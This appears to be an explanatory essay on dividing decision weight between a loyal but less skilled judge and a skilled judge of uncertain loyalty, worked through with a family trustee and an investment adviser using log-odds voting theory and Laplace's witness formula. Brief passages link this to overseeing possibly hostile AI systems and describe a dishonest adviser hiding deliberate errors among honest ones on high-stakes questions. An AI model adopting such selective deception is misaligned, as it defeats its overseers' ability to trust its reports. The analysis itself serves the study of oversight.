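# How to divide decision weight between a trustworthy but weak judge and a competent but untrusted one

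## The two judges and the decision they share

People making a decision can often consult two advisers, one who is loyal but knows little about the subject, and one who knows it well but whose loyalty is uncertain. How much weight to give each is an old practical question. The answer is partly mathematical and draws on voting theory, statistics, economics and, more recently, research on artificial intelligence.

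The *weak judge* has reliable values but low skill, while the *strong judge* has high skill but uncertain values. A judge can be a person, a committee, a computer program, or anything else that answers the question at hand.

Suppose the trustee of a family trust is an aunt of the children who will inherit. She wants what is best for them but has never been confident reading a balance sheet. She works with an investment adviser who has spent his career in the markets. He may be honest, or he may be taking commission from a fund company that wants the family's money in its products. Every few months he brings a proposal, the trustee forms her own view of it, and each of them says yes or no. A *split* is when their answers differ, and the family needs a rule for deciding what to do then.

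Suppose that the trustee, on her own, gets such questions right with probability p = 0.7. The adviser privately finds the right answer with probability q = 0.95. The family thinks he shares their interests and reports what he finds with probability t = 0.9, which is their *trust* in him. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Treating trust as a probability has a precedent in economic theory. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) includes the case of a sender who is truthful with some probability and otherwise has his own motives.

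English law already puts trustees in this position. Part II (Investment) of the Trustee Act 2000 normally requires a trustee to "obtain and consider proper advice" before investing. Advice is proper if the trustee reasonably believes that the adviser's ability and practical experience qualify him to give it. This definition covers the adviser's skill but not whom he works for, and the duty to "consider" advice doesn't specify how much weight the trustee must give it.

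### Skill and values

*Skill* means the probability that a judge privately finds the right answer, whatever it then reports. The judge's values determine what it reports once it has an answer. Skill and values are easy to confuse because a client sees only the report.

The clearest way to separate skill from honesty is to imagine an *opposed judge*, a strong judge with wrong values that reports the opposite of what it finds. An opposed adviser with a skill of 0.6 gives the family the right answer 40 per cent of the time, because he misreads the question that often and then reverses the mistake. If his skill rises to 0.95, he gives the right answer only 5 per cent of the time. The same improvement takes an honest adviser from 60 per cent right to 95. More skill therefore makes honest advice better and opposed advice worse, so a single score for an adviser's "quality" cannot show whether hiring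 someone more skilled would help the family or harm it.

*Should one trust experts?* (Duijf, 2021) compares two experts. One judges correctly only 60 per cent of the time but fully shares the client's interests. The other never makes a mistake, but his interests match the client's only 60 per cent of the time. Both give advice that serves the client in 60 per cent of cases, so she can't tell which expert she has by counting right and wrong answers. More training would help the first expert, but only a change in incentives would improve the second expert's advice.

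Real financial advisers seem to have both faults. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients, and found that the advisers typically invested their own money just as they told clients to. They traded often, chased recent returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Their net returns were −3 per cent a year, about the same as their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. Much costly advice therefore comes from mistaken beliefs, but some comes from self-interest. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. The Canadian evidence also shows that a professional title does not guarantee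 that an adviser is "strong"; the family's adviser has a skill of 0.95 only by assumption.

Across five experiments, *The Implicit Honesty Premium* (2020) found that people discounted advice more heavily when they suspected deliberate bias than when they suspected honest error, even when the experimenters disclosed how accurate the advice was. For a single yes/no question with a known chance of error, the extra discount is hard to defend, since a wrong answer does the same harm whatever its cause. It makes more sense when the known accuracy is only an average over many decisions, because a dishonest adviser can choose when to be wrong and may wait for the decision with the most at stake.

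### A few terms from probability

A *probability* of 0.7 means that the trustee is right on about seven such questions in ten. *Odds* divide the chance of being right by the chance of being wrong, so the trustee's odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 (seven to three). An adviser known to be honest would have odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The difference between the two looks larger in odds than in probabilities, and odds give the better picture because the honest adviser makes one mistake for every six the trustee makes.

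*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The trustee's are 0.85 and the honest adviser's are 2.94. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Someone who is right only 30 per cent of the time has log-odds of −0.85, the trustee's figure with the sign reversed. This makes sense because anyone who knew that record could do as well as the trustee by taking the opposite of the advice. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so separate pieces of evidence can be added up like votes.

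Two judges' errors are *independent* if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is. We can then multiply their probabilities, so the trustee and an honest adviser would both be wrong on 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5 per cent of questions and both right on 66.5 per cent. They would disagree on the remaining 32 per cent, even though neither is cheating.

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of an answer before either judge has spoken. Suppose only one in five of the proposals that reach the family is good, so the prior odds of a good one are 1 to 4. If the trustee is right 70 per cent of the time on good and bad proposals alike, her yes multiplies those odds by seven thirds (0.7/0.3), making them 7 to 12. That is a probability of about 37 per cent, so a proposal she approves is still more likely to be bad than good.

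### Three things "weight" can mean

"Give the adviser 70 per cent of the weight" sounds like one instruction, but it can mean three different things.

In a yes/no choice, weight means votes. With 70 votes against 30, the adviser wins every split, as he would with 51 or 99, so between two voters the size of the lead hardly matters. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, separate a voter's weight from his power to change the result. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the best weights are proportional to each voter's log-odds of being right. A voter's weight is then the same in any group, but it may make him a dictator in one and a "dummy" in another, the game theorist's name for a voter who never affects the outcome. In their example, three people are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, and the best rule lets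 the third decide alone. If the first were right 65 per cent of the time, simple majority would be best, because the two less able members would together outweigh the ablest. Two judges who disagree can't form such a coalition, so the one with the larger weight always decides.

When the answer is a number, a judge's weight is instead their share of an average. Suppose the trust owns a house, which the trustee values at £400,000 and the adviser at £500,000. A 70 per cent weight on the adviser gives £470,000, and each extra percentage point adds £1,000. Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice this way. A person makes an estimate, hears someone else's and revises, and the psychologists calculate the percentage weight of the advice in the final figure. Work on the *effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* uses this measure to study how heavily people should rely on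 advice. In an average, the less skilled judge can deserve some weight even if they are never the better of the two, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the house is really worth £460,000, the trustee is £60,000 too low and the adviser £40,000 too high, and a 60 per cent weight on the adviser gives the correct value.

The third meaning is a share of control. The adviser might run 70 per cent of the fund as he sees fit while the trustee manages the rest. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse a medical version, in which a designer decides what patient information to give an AI system that could be helpful or hostile. If a quarter of the patients need treatment, and the AI receives only a characteristic that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest, a hostile system can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. Letting the system influence more patients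 improves the best possible outcome but also makes the worst one worse.

The harm a dishonest adviser can do depends on which of these meanings applies. If he holds 70 per cent of the votes, he can impose a wrong answer whenever he and the trustee disagree. If his valuation has 70 per cent of the weight in an average, inflating it by £100,000 raises the final figure by £70,000. If he controls 70 per cent of the fund, he can ruin that part whatever the trustee decides, but he can't touch the other 30 per cent.

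Control also changes which decisions come up. An adviser with signing power can enter deals, good or bad, that nobody would have offered the trustee. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call the actions open to an agent its "reach". They conclude that handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement in values, while handing over a particular kind of decision can be reasonable with much less. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on how people rely on AI advisers, also separates choosing an adviser to consult from authorising it to act. In practice the difference can be small. In the model in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), an organisation commits in advance to carrying out a risky project if its adviser recommends it, so the adviser is making the decision even though people would still call its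 recommendation advice.

### What the simplest version assumes

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states most of the assumptions behind the basic theory of weighted voting: there are exactly two options, one of which is correct; each is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one; and the voters choose independently. The simplest form of the two-judge problem also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

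All four can fail in the family's case. There may be no single right answer if one child needs income now and another wants growth. The prior odds are unlikely to be even when salesmen choose which proposals to bring. When the odds are uneven, Shapley and Grofman keep each person's weight the same and require a larger majority for the less likely option. The two errors are not equally costly either, since approving a bad investment may lose the children their home, while refusing a good one only leaves the money in the bank. Independence is perhaps the most doubtful of the four, because the trustee may well have formed her view by reading the brochure the adviser gave her.

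Voting theory also assumes that all the voters have the same objectives. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), one of the founding papers on weighted voting, concerns people with "identical objectives" who differ only in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. In the two-judge problem, the trustee can't make this assumption because she can't tell whether the adviser's objectives are identical to hers.

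### Who has faced the problem

Rulers faced this problem early. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, quote the sociologist Max Weber on rulers who wanted to use experts' knowledge "without having to abdicate in their favor". They analyse a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Company boards face a similar problem with consultants, whose career concerns can pull their recommendations away from what the company needs. People who supervise AI systems face the newest and perhaps hardest version, since they may be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation is an honest error or a deliberate one.

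Duijf poses almost exactly this two-judge problem for a single yes/no question. His layperson has a known skill and trustworthy interests, since they are her own. His expert is more skilled but has interests that match hers only with some probability. When their interests conflict, the expert aims at the opposite of what she needs. She should defer when the expert's advice, allowing for that possible conflict, is at least as likely to be right as her own opinion. In Duijf's example, a family doctor has a skill of 0.9 and interests that match the patient's on 80 per cent of occasions. The doctor's advice then serves the patient 74 per cent of the time, so a patient whose own skill is below 0.74 should follow it. The trustee's adviser passes the same test, at 86 per cent against the trustee's 70. Duijf assumes independent errors. He is confident that his main conclusion would hold under some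 dependence, but he does not work out that case.

A more recent model, in *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), makes a more pessimistic assumption about what a disloyal adviser might do. The decision-maker has some information of her own, and her adviser is truthful with a known probability. When he is not truthful he may say anything, and she plans for the most damaging thing he could say. If the question is whether a statement is true or false, she should ignore him unless he is more likely than not to be truthful. If he is, and she can adjust her action finely to her beliefs, she takes his moderate reports at face value and treats his extreme ones as less extreme.

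Neither paper covers the whole problem. Duijf's rule determines whom to follow on one question, but not how to average two valuations or how much of a fund to hand over. Dworczak and Smolin do not consider what happens when the two judges make the same mistakes. No one seems to have treated all of this in one place, so the answers have to come from work on weighted voting, combining forecasts, models of disloyal advisers, and algorithms that use untrusted advice. Unattributed calculations using the trustee's figures are short derivations, not published results.

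## Weights when both judges want the right answer

Suppose for now that the family knows its adviser is honest. He and the trustee then differ only in skill. If their errors are independent, voting theory gives a complete answer to how their judgments should be weighted.

The theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group that settles a yes/no question by majority vote. It assumes that members err independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Condorcet showed that the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, for example, Shapley and Grofman give the majority's chance of being right as 64.8 per cent in a group of three and 71 per cent in a group of seven. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*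 (2026) describes later versions in which members can differ in ability, as long as their average probability of being right is above one half.

In a small group, though, equal votes can do harm. Suppose the trustee's sister, who is also right 70 per cent of the time, joins the trustee and the adviser, and each has one vote. The majority is right on 88.9 per cent of questions, while the adviser alone would have been right on 95 per cent. The sisters outvote him on 11 per cent of questions, and they are wrong on more than three-quarters of those.

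### From Bayes' rule to log-odds

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right, given some evidence, equal the prior odds times the probability of that evidence if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.

Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, so the prior odds are 1, and the adviser says yes to a proposal while the trustee says no. If the proposal is good, the adviser is right and the trustee is wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. If it is bad, the reverse is true, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. The first figure is 8.14 times the second, so the odds that the proposal is good are 8.14 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent.

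Dividing the adviser's odds of being right (19) by the trustee's (2.33) gives the same 8.14. The shortcut works for any number of judges, because independence lets us multiply their probabilities:

odds that yes is right = (product of the odds of everyone who says yes) ÷ (product of the odds of everyone who says no)

In terms of log-odds, yes is the likelier answer exactly when those of the people who say yes add up to more than those of the people who say no. So if each judge's vote has the weight

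w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is that judge's skill, the weighted majority always picks the likelier answer. No other rule can be right more often. Any rule that gives different decisions must choose the less likely answer for some pattern of votes, and it can't make up the loss elsewhere, because the weighted rule already makes the best choice for every other pattern.

The economists Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley proved it independently. He and Grofman later learned that it was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory, where nobody had connected it with group decisions. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) equate it with "naive Bayes", a standard machine learning method. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for combining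 the answers of several AI language models, and proves that a plain majority is best when all the models are equally accurate.

### A group of five

Shapley and Grofman illustrate the theorem with five people whose probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If one of the two most accurate members decides alone, the group is right 90.0 per cent of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the best weighted rule 92.7 per cent.

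Members who are right only 60 per cent of the time can improve on one who is right 90 per cent of the time. Under the weighted rule, the two ablest members decide whenever they agree, and they are both right on 81 per cent of questions. On another 18 per cent they disagree and their votes cancel. The other three then break the tie by majority, and are right 64.8 per cent of the time. The group's overall chance of being right is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927. Either of the ablest members deciding alone would be right on only half of the disputed questions.

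For this example, Shapley and Grofman give weights of 0.9542 for the ablest members and 0.1761 for the others. They describe these as logarithms "to the base e", but they are base-10 logarithms. The natural logarithms are 2.197 and 0.405. The error doesn't affect any decision, because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same number.

Many other weights would do equally well. Every possible vote would still go the same way if each of the ablest members had 47 per cent of the vote and each of the others had 2 per cent, or if the shares were 26 and 16 per cent. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves that many different weights do equally well in any group, because accuracy depends only on which combinations of voters can win. Log-odds weights are special only because they are right for every group.

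### With two judges, the heavier one decides

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, work out when a group should follow its best member alone. If the two answers are equally likely and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should do so exactly when that member's weight exceeds the sum of the other weights. With two judges there is only one other weight, so the group should follow the better judge whenever their skills differ at all.

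The table shows every possible case for the trustee and an honest adviser.

| Trustee | Adviser | Share of questions | Result if the adviser's weight is larger | Result if the trustee's weight is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 66.5% | right | right |
| wrong | right | 28.5% | right | wrong |
| right | wrong | 3.5% | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | 1.5% | wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | | | **95%** | **70%** |

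The weights matter only in the two middle rows, where the judges disagree. The family is right 95 per cent of the time whether the adviser has 60 per cent of the vote or 90. If his share drops below half, accuracy falls straight to 70 per cent. No division of the votes does better than 95 per cent, and the only one that gives a figure between the two is an exact tie broken by a coin toss, which would give 82.5 per cent.

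The family could give the 90/10 weights an effect by drawing lots when the two judges disagree, with the trustee having a one-in-ten chance of winning. That would lower the family's accuracy to 92.5 per cent. If the adviser is honest and the better judge, each disagreement the trustee wins makes a mistake more likely, even though sharing the decisions may feel fairer or more prudent.

The trustee's opinion is still informative. The adviser has a 97.8 per cent chance of being right when she agrees with him and an 89.1 per cent chance when she disagrees. A mistake is about five times as likely when she disagrees, although following him is still the better choice. Knowing this is useful if the family can do something besides saying yes or no, such as asking a third person.

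### Several weak judges

With more than two judges, the size of the lead starts to matter. Three judges have two possible weighted majority rules, if we ignore which judge is which and leave out ties. *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reports seven rules for five judges and 172,958 for nine.

Suppose the family consults the honest adviser and several aunts, each as skilled as the trustee and each making mistakes independently. The adviser's weight is 2.94 and each aunt's is 0.85. Three aunts who agree have a combined weight of 2.54, so the adviser still outweighs them. Four have 3.39 and should outvote him. If all four oppose him, they have about a 61 per cent chance of being right.

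In a larger family, some of the aunts will side with him, and their weights add to his. He should lose only when at least four more aunts oppose him than support him. With ten aunts, at least seven would have to oppose him.

Adding four aunts to the adviser raises the family's accuracy only from 95 per cent to 95.4, because the four rarely all oppose him. Adding ten raises it to 97.2. Without the adviser, it would take fifteen aunts voting by simple majority to match his 95 per cent. These figures assume that errors are independent, and aunts who read the same newspaper would add much less.

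A panel of weak judges can improve by adding people who are even less skilled. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove in *Are Two Better than One?* that adding two members to a group with an odd number of voters makes its simple majority more accurate if the newcomers' combined weight is greater than that of any existing member. If everyone in the group has a skill of 0.7, and so a weight of 0.85, two newcomers with skills of 0.6 and 0.65 meet this condition because their combined weight is 1.02. The trustee and her sister don't meet it when they join the adviser, because their combined weight is 1.69 and his is 2.94.

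Getting the strong judge's weight roughly right may be enough. *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) studies groups in which the most competent member has several votes and everyone else has one. Accuracy falls steadily as that member's number of votes moves above or below its best value. For the adviser and four aunts, the best number is three, which makes the family right 95.4 per cent of the time. If he has five votes, he always decides, and accuracy is 95.0 per cent. If he has only one, it drops to 90.3 per cent. Overweighting a strong judge therefore reduces accuracy much less here than underweighting him, though only because he is honest.

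### Weights that change with confidence

So far each judge has had one fixed weight, based on average accuracy, but someone who is right 70 per cent of the time may be much surer of some answers than others. *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (Dietrich 2006) extends the theorem to people who report probabilities instead of votes. If good and bad proposals are equally common, a person who thinks a proposal has probability x of being good contributes ln(x / (1 − x)) to the total. A trustee who is 95 per cent sure therefore contributes 2.94 on that question, as much as the adviser normally does. If she is 97 per cent sure, she contributes 3.48 and outweighs him.

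Following whoever is surer can make two judges more accurate than either one alone. Suppose the adviser is 99 per cent sure of his answer on four proposals in five and 79 per cent sure on the fifth, which averages to 95 per cent. If the trustee is 95 per cent sure on that same fifth, following whoever is surer raises the family's accuracy to 98.2 per cent. If she is instead 95 per cent sure on a random fifth of the proposals, accuracy rises only to 95.6 per cent, because the adviser is already 99 per cent sure on most of those.

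The method needs no estimate of anyone's overall skill, but it does require each judge's stated probabilities to match the facts, which Dietrich calls *calibration*. When the trustee says she is 95 per cent sure, she must be right 95 per cent of the time. If she is right on only 80 per cent of those occasions, her opinion deserves a weight of 1.39, less than half the weight her stated confidence would give it. Dietrich notes that people who answer at random and liars also fail to be calibrated. Self-reported confidence is therefore safer for weighting the weak judge than for weighting an adviser who might be dishonest, since he could claim to be certain every time.

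A second difficulty arises when the prior odds are uneven. Suppose one proposal in five is good, and the trustee and the adviser, after studying a particular one separately, each give it a 40 per cent chance of being good. Each has found evidence that raised the chance from 20 per cent to 40, and if their evidence is independent, the two findings together raise it to 64 per cent. The family should therefore not necessarily refuse, even though each judge thinks the proposal is probably bad. Adding the judges' log-odds would give only 31 per cent, because both reports already include the poor prior and the sum would count it twice. Dietrich's formula corrects for this by removing the prior from all but one of the reports.

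### Uneven odds and unequal costs

With plain yes/no votes, uneven prior odds change only the majority that a proposal needs. Nitzan and Paroush's 1984 theorem gives the size of the change: the prior is a constant added to the total, and so are the costs of the two kinds of mistake. The family should approve a proposal if

(weights for yes) − (weights for no) + ln(prior odds) + ln(cost ratio) > 0,

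where the cost ratio is the loss from refusing a good proposal divided by the loss from approving a bad one.

If only one proposal in five is good, the logarithm of the prior odds is −1.39, so the weights for yes must exceed the weights for no by more than 1.39. When the adviser says yes and the trustee says no, the difference is 2.10, so the proposal is still approved. If approving a bad proposal is also four times as harmful as refusing a good one, the required lead doubles to 2.77. A proposal that only the adviser supports then fails. If both say yes, the total is 3.79 and the proposal passes, so the trustee in effect has a veto.

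Sometimes the prior is so lopsided that advice can't change the decision. If only one in fifty of a salesman's proposals is good, the yes side needs a lead of more than 3.89, which exceeds the two judges' combined weight. Even a proposal they both liked would have only a 47.5 per cent chance of being good. If accepting a bad proposal is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the family should turn down all his proposals without paying for the adviser's opinion.

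Separating the weights from the threshold also helps when people disagree. One child may dread losing the house while another worries more about missed opportunities. Dietrich shows that log-odds weights follow from a weaker principle than maximising expected benefit. The principle is that if a group chooses an answer on some evidence, it should also choose that answer on evidence that makes the answer more probable. The children can therefore accept the same weights for the trustee and the adviser, and argue only about how large a lead a proposal needs.

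Giving each judge a single weight assumes that the judge is equally good at recognising good and bad proposals. Suppose the trustee is cautious, and rejects 90 per cent of the bad ones but approves only half of the good ones. If the two kinds are equally common, her overall skill is still 0.7. In Dietrich's more general formula, her yes has a weight of ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and her no a weight of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. Her approval is much stronger evidence than her refusal because she seldom approves anything.

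### When nobody knows the exact skills

Setting these weights requires knowing each judge's skill as a number, and people rarely know that about one another. Shapley and Grofman reply that many advisers have a track record, and that colleagues can rate those who don't. But records are often short, and Berend and Kontorovich point out that when a group has to estimate its members' skills from past answers, no single rule is best for every possible set of true skills.

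The objection matters little with two yes/no voters. If the answers are equally likely and mistakes equally costly, the family needs to know only which judge is better. They should follow the adviser whenever the two disagree, whether his skill is 0.95 or 0.75. The exact figures matter when there are more judges, or when uneven odds or costs move the threshold.

Several papers examine larger groups that know how their members rank in skill but not how skilled each one is. They compare the *expert rule*, which always follows the best member, with simple majority by how likely each is to be optimal. A rule is optimal if it makes the best choice for every possible pattern of votes. The expert rule is optimal only if the group should follow the best member even when everyone else disagrees.

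Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, assumed that log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, in which small weights are common and large ones rare. The expert rule is optimal when one person's weight exceeds the sum of all the others. Each additional person on the other side halves the chance of this, so for any given person among n it is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n people may be the best, so the expert rule is optimal with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹. For three people, the expert rule is optimal with probability 0.75 and simple majority with probability 0.25. For five, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.01.

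The result doesn't depend entirely on the exponential distribution. When Nitzan and Paroush simulated groups of five whose skills were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the expert rule was optimal in 19.9 per cent of cases and simple majority in 2.2 per cent. A compromise that follows the best member unless the next three all oppose him, and ignores the fifth, was optimal in 22.9 per cent. In *Between the expert and majority rules*, Berend and Sapir analyse families of such compromises under Sapir's assumption and find that none is as likely to be optimal as the expert rule.

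Berend and Sapir warn in their 2006 paper that a rule which is more likely to be optimal isn't necessarily right more often, so these percentages don't rank the rules by accuracy. A rule can fall short of optimal because of one rare pattern of votes and still do well on nearly all the others. For instance, the expert rule is not optimal for the adviser and four aunts, but using it instead of the optimal rule lowers the family's chance of being right by less than half a percentage point.

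The same paper shows that no general law favours the expert. For some distributions of skill, the chance that the expert rule is optimal shrinks arbitrarily fast as the group grows, while for others it rises towards certainty. A ranking of members by skill is not enough to decide whether a large group should follow its best member, because it leaves out how far ahead that member is.

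## How doubt about values limits the strong judge's weight

So far we have assumed that the adviser is honest, but the family sees a one in ten chance that his values are wrong. In the simplest bad case, he is an opposed judge, who works out the answer and then reports the other one.

His report can then be right in two ways. He may be honest and have read the proposal correctly, or he may be opposed and have misread it, in which case his lie happens to be true. Adding the two probabilities gives his *effective reliability*, the chance that his report is right once the family allows for doubt about his values:

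r = tq + (1 − t)(1 − q)

With a skill q of 0.95 and trust t of 0.9, the first part is 0.855 and the second is 0.005, so r is 0.86.

The formula goes back to Laplace's *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter in the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability. Laplace imagined a witness who announces that a white ball has come out of an urn. The witness has some probability of not trying to deceive, his "veracity", and some probability of not being mistaken. Laplace pointed out that the witness's statement is true if he is neither lying nor mistaken, and also if he is both.

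A one-in-ten chance of disloyalty cuts the adviser's weight by more than a third, from 2.94 to ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. Three agreeing aunts, with a combined weight of 2.54, can now outvote him, whereas before it took four. When all three oppose him, they are right about 67 per cent of the time.

If good and bad proposals are equally common, the adviser's verdict still prevails over the trustee's alone, but he is right in only 72 per cent of their disagreements, compared with 89 per cent if he were known to be honest. When only one proposal in five is good, a yes from an adviser known to be honest still prevails over the trustee's no. If his honesty is in doubt, his yes outweighs her no by only 0.97 in log-odds, short of the required 1.39, so the family should refuse, even though he is still the better judge of the two.

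### The ceiling on the weight

Rearranging the formula shows what extra skill can do for an adviser whom the family doesn't fully trust:

r = (1 − t) + (2t − 1)q

As q approaches 1, r approaches t. Laplace likewise noted that the probability that a witness who is never mistaken is right equals the probability that he is truthful. The adviser's weight therefore cannot exceed ln(t/(1 − t)), which is 2.20 when trust is 0.9.

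| Skill | Weight if certainly honest | Weight at trust 0.9 | Weight at trust 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 |
| 1.00 | unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 |

Raising an adviser's skill from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts his mistakes by four fifths. For an honest adviser, this adds 1.65 to his weight, almost as much as two more aunts on his side. At a trust of 0.9, it adds only 0.30. Three agreeing aunts should outvote even an infallible adviser at that level of trust, whereas it would take six to outvote an honest one with a skill of 0.99.

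Swapping the values of trust and skill leaves r unchanged, so an adviser with a skill of 0.95 and a trust of 0.9 deserves the same weight as one with a skill of 0.9 and a trust of 0.95. Raising the lower of the two does more good. If the family could raise its trust in the adviser from 0.9 to 0.95, perhaps by seeing who pays him, his effective reliability would rise to 0.905. Eliminating all his honest mistakes would raise it only to 0.90.

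### When to follow the strong judge

If the two answers are equally likely and the two mistakes equally bad, the family should follow the adviser in a split when r is greater than p, the trustee's skill. This is Duijf's test, and solving it for q gives the skill that the adviser needs. When trust is above one half, the family should follow him only if

q > (p + t − 1) / (2t − 1)

If the adviser is certainly honest, his skill only has to exceed the trustee's 0.7. That threshold rises to 0.75 at a trust of 0.9, to 0.83 at 0.8, and to 0.9 at 0.75. At a trust of 0.7, an infallible adviser would only equal the trustee. Below that, no skill is enough, because even an adviser who always finds the right answer reports it only when he is honest.

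As trust falls, the required skill rises slowly at first and then very fast. It is 0.72 when trust is 0.95 and 0.75 when trust is 0.9, so a family unsure which of those trust values is right can mostly ignore the difference. Doubt between 0.7 and 0.8 matters much more, because the answer decides whether hiring an expert makes sense at all. The calculation holds trust fixed while skill varies, which may be too generous if more skilled advisers are harder to check.

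### Other ways for values to be wrong

An adviser with bad values might be indifferent to the family and answer at random, rather than reverse every answer. He would then be right half the time when his values are wrong, so r = tq + (1 − t)/2. His effective reliability is 0.905, and it cannot exceed (1 + t)/2, or 0.95. Indifference harms the family about half as much as opposition.

He might also be opposed only on some questions. If his values are wrong, and this leads him to reverse his answer in a fraction s of cases, then

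r = q − (1 − t)s(2q − 1)

An adviser who would cheat on one question in ten has an effective reliability of 0.941. If he would cheat on half, chosen without any pattern, it falls to 0.905, the same as for random reports.

Finally, the strong judge might lean towards one answer. An adviser on commission, for example, recommends every proposal, good or bad, rather than reversing his true view of each. Laplace's formula for a draw from many numbered tickets assumes that a lying witness has no motive to name one wrong ticket rather than another. Laplace admitted that this assumption can fail and that such considerations are very hard to put into a formula.

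When there are only two answers, this case is easy to handle with Dietrich's separate weights for yes and no. If the proposal is good, the adviser says yes with probability 0.955, because he does so whenever he is dishonest and nearly always when he is honest. If it is bad, he says yes with probability 0.145. His yes therefore has a weight of ln(0.955/0.145) = 1.88. His no has a weight of ln(0.855/0.045) = 2.94, the same as an honest adviser's, because only an honest adviser ever says no, so the ceiling applies only to his yes.

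The table compares these cases for a skill of 0.95 and a trust of 0.9.

| What the adviser does if his values are wrong | Effective reliability | Weight | Highest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses every answer | 0.86 | 1.82 | 2.20 |
| Answers at random | 0.905 | 2.25 | 2.94 |
| Reverses one answer in ten | 0.941 | 2.77 | 4.60 |
| Always says yes | 0.905 | yes 1.88, no 2.94 | yes 2.30, no unlimited |

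Complete opposition gives the lowest reliability of any behaviour, because an adviser who can find the right answer 95 per cent of the time can be wrong at most 95 per cent of the time, even if he tries to be. A family that doesn't know how its adviser might cheat can therefore use 0.86 as a cautious figure.

But it is cautious only on average across all the questions. Suppose the adviser would cheat on the tenth of the questions with the most money at stake. His effective reliability is then 0.95 on the small questions and 0.86 on the large ones. A single weight based on the average of 0.941 would be slightly too low for the small questions and much too high for the large ones, where the family could lose its house.

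Economic theory gives some reason to expect this pattern. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations he then benefits from exploiting that reputation. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends the model to agents whose private information is itself imperfect. Honest mistakes then give cover to dishonest ones, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. In the family's case the cover is good, because an honest adviser is wrong on 5 per cent of questions and one who cheats on every hundredth question is wrong on 5.9 per cent.

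### Why a known opponent is useful

If the family knows that an adviser opposes them, they can do the opposite of what he recommends, as they could with anyone who is usually wrong. In Dietrich's weighted rule, such a voter has a negative weight, so his vote for one answer counts towards the other. An opposed adviser with a skill of 0.95 has a weight of −2.94, and his advice is as informative as that of an honest adviser with the same skill.

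The family loses information because it doesn't know whether the adviser is honest or opposed. At a trust of one half, r is 0.5 whatever his skill, so his weight is zero, even though a skilled adviser of either kind would be very useful if they knew which he was. At the family's actual trust of 0.9, following his advice is right 86 per cent of the time. Finding out for certain whether he is honest would raise the accuracy to 95 per cent, even if he turned out to be opposed, because they could then reverse his advice.

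The same distinction arises when people pay strangers online to label data. In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu score each worker by adding the share of positive items labelled correctly to the share of negative items labelled correctly, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. A perfect worker scores 1 and someone who labels at random scores 0. Squaring removes the sign, so a worker who flips every label scores as well as an equally skilled honest one. An adviser known to be honest and one known to be opposed would both score 0.81, while one who is equally likely to be either would score 0. In a simulation with ten good workers, ten random ones and ten malicious ones, every malicious worker scored higher than every random one.

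Their method can detect and correct flipped labels without knowing the true answers, but it starts from the majority's opinion and measures each worker against it. Two judges who disagree have no majority, so the family could not tell from the answers alone whether it had an opposed adviser or a competent one working with an incompetent trustee.

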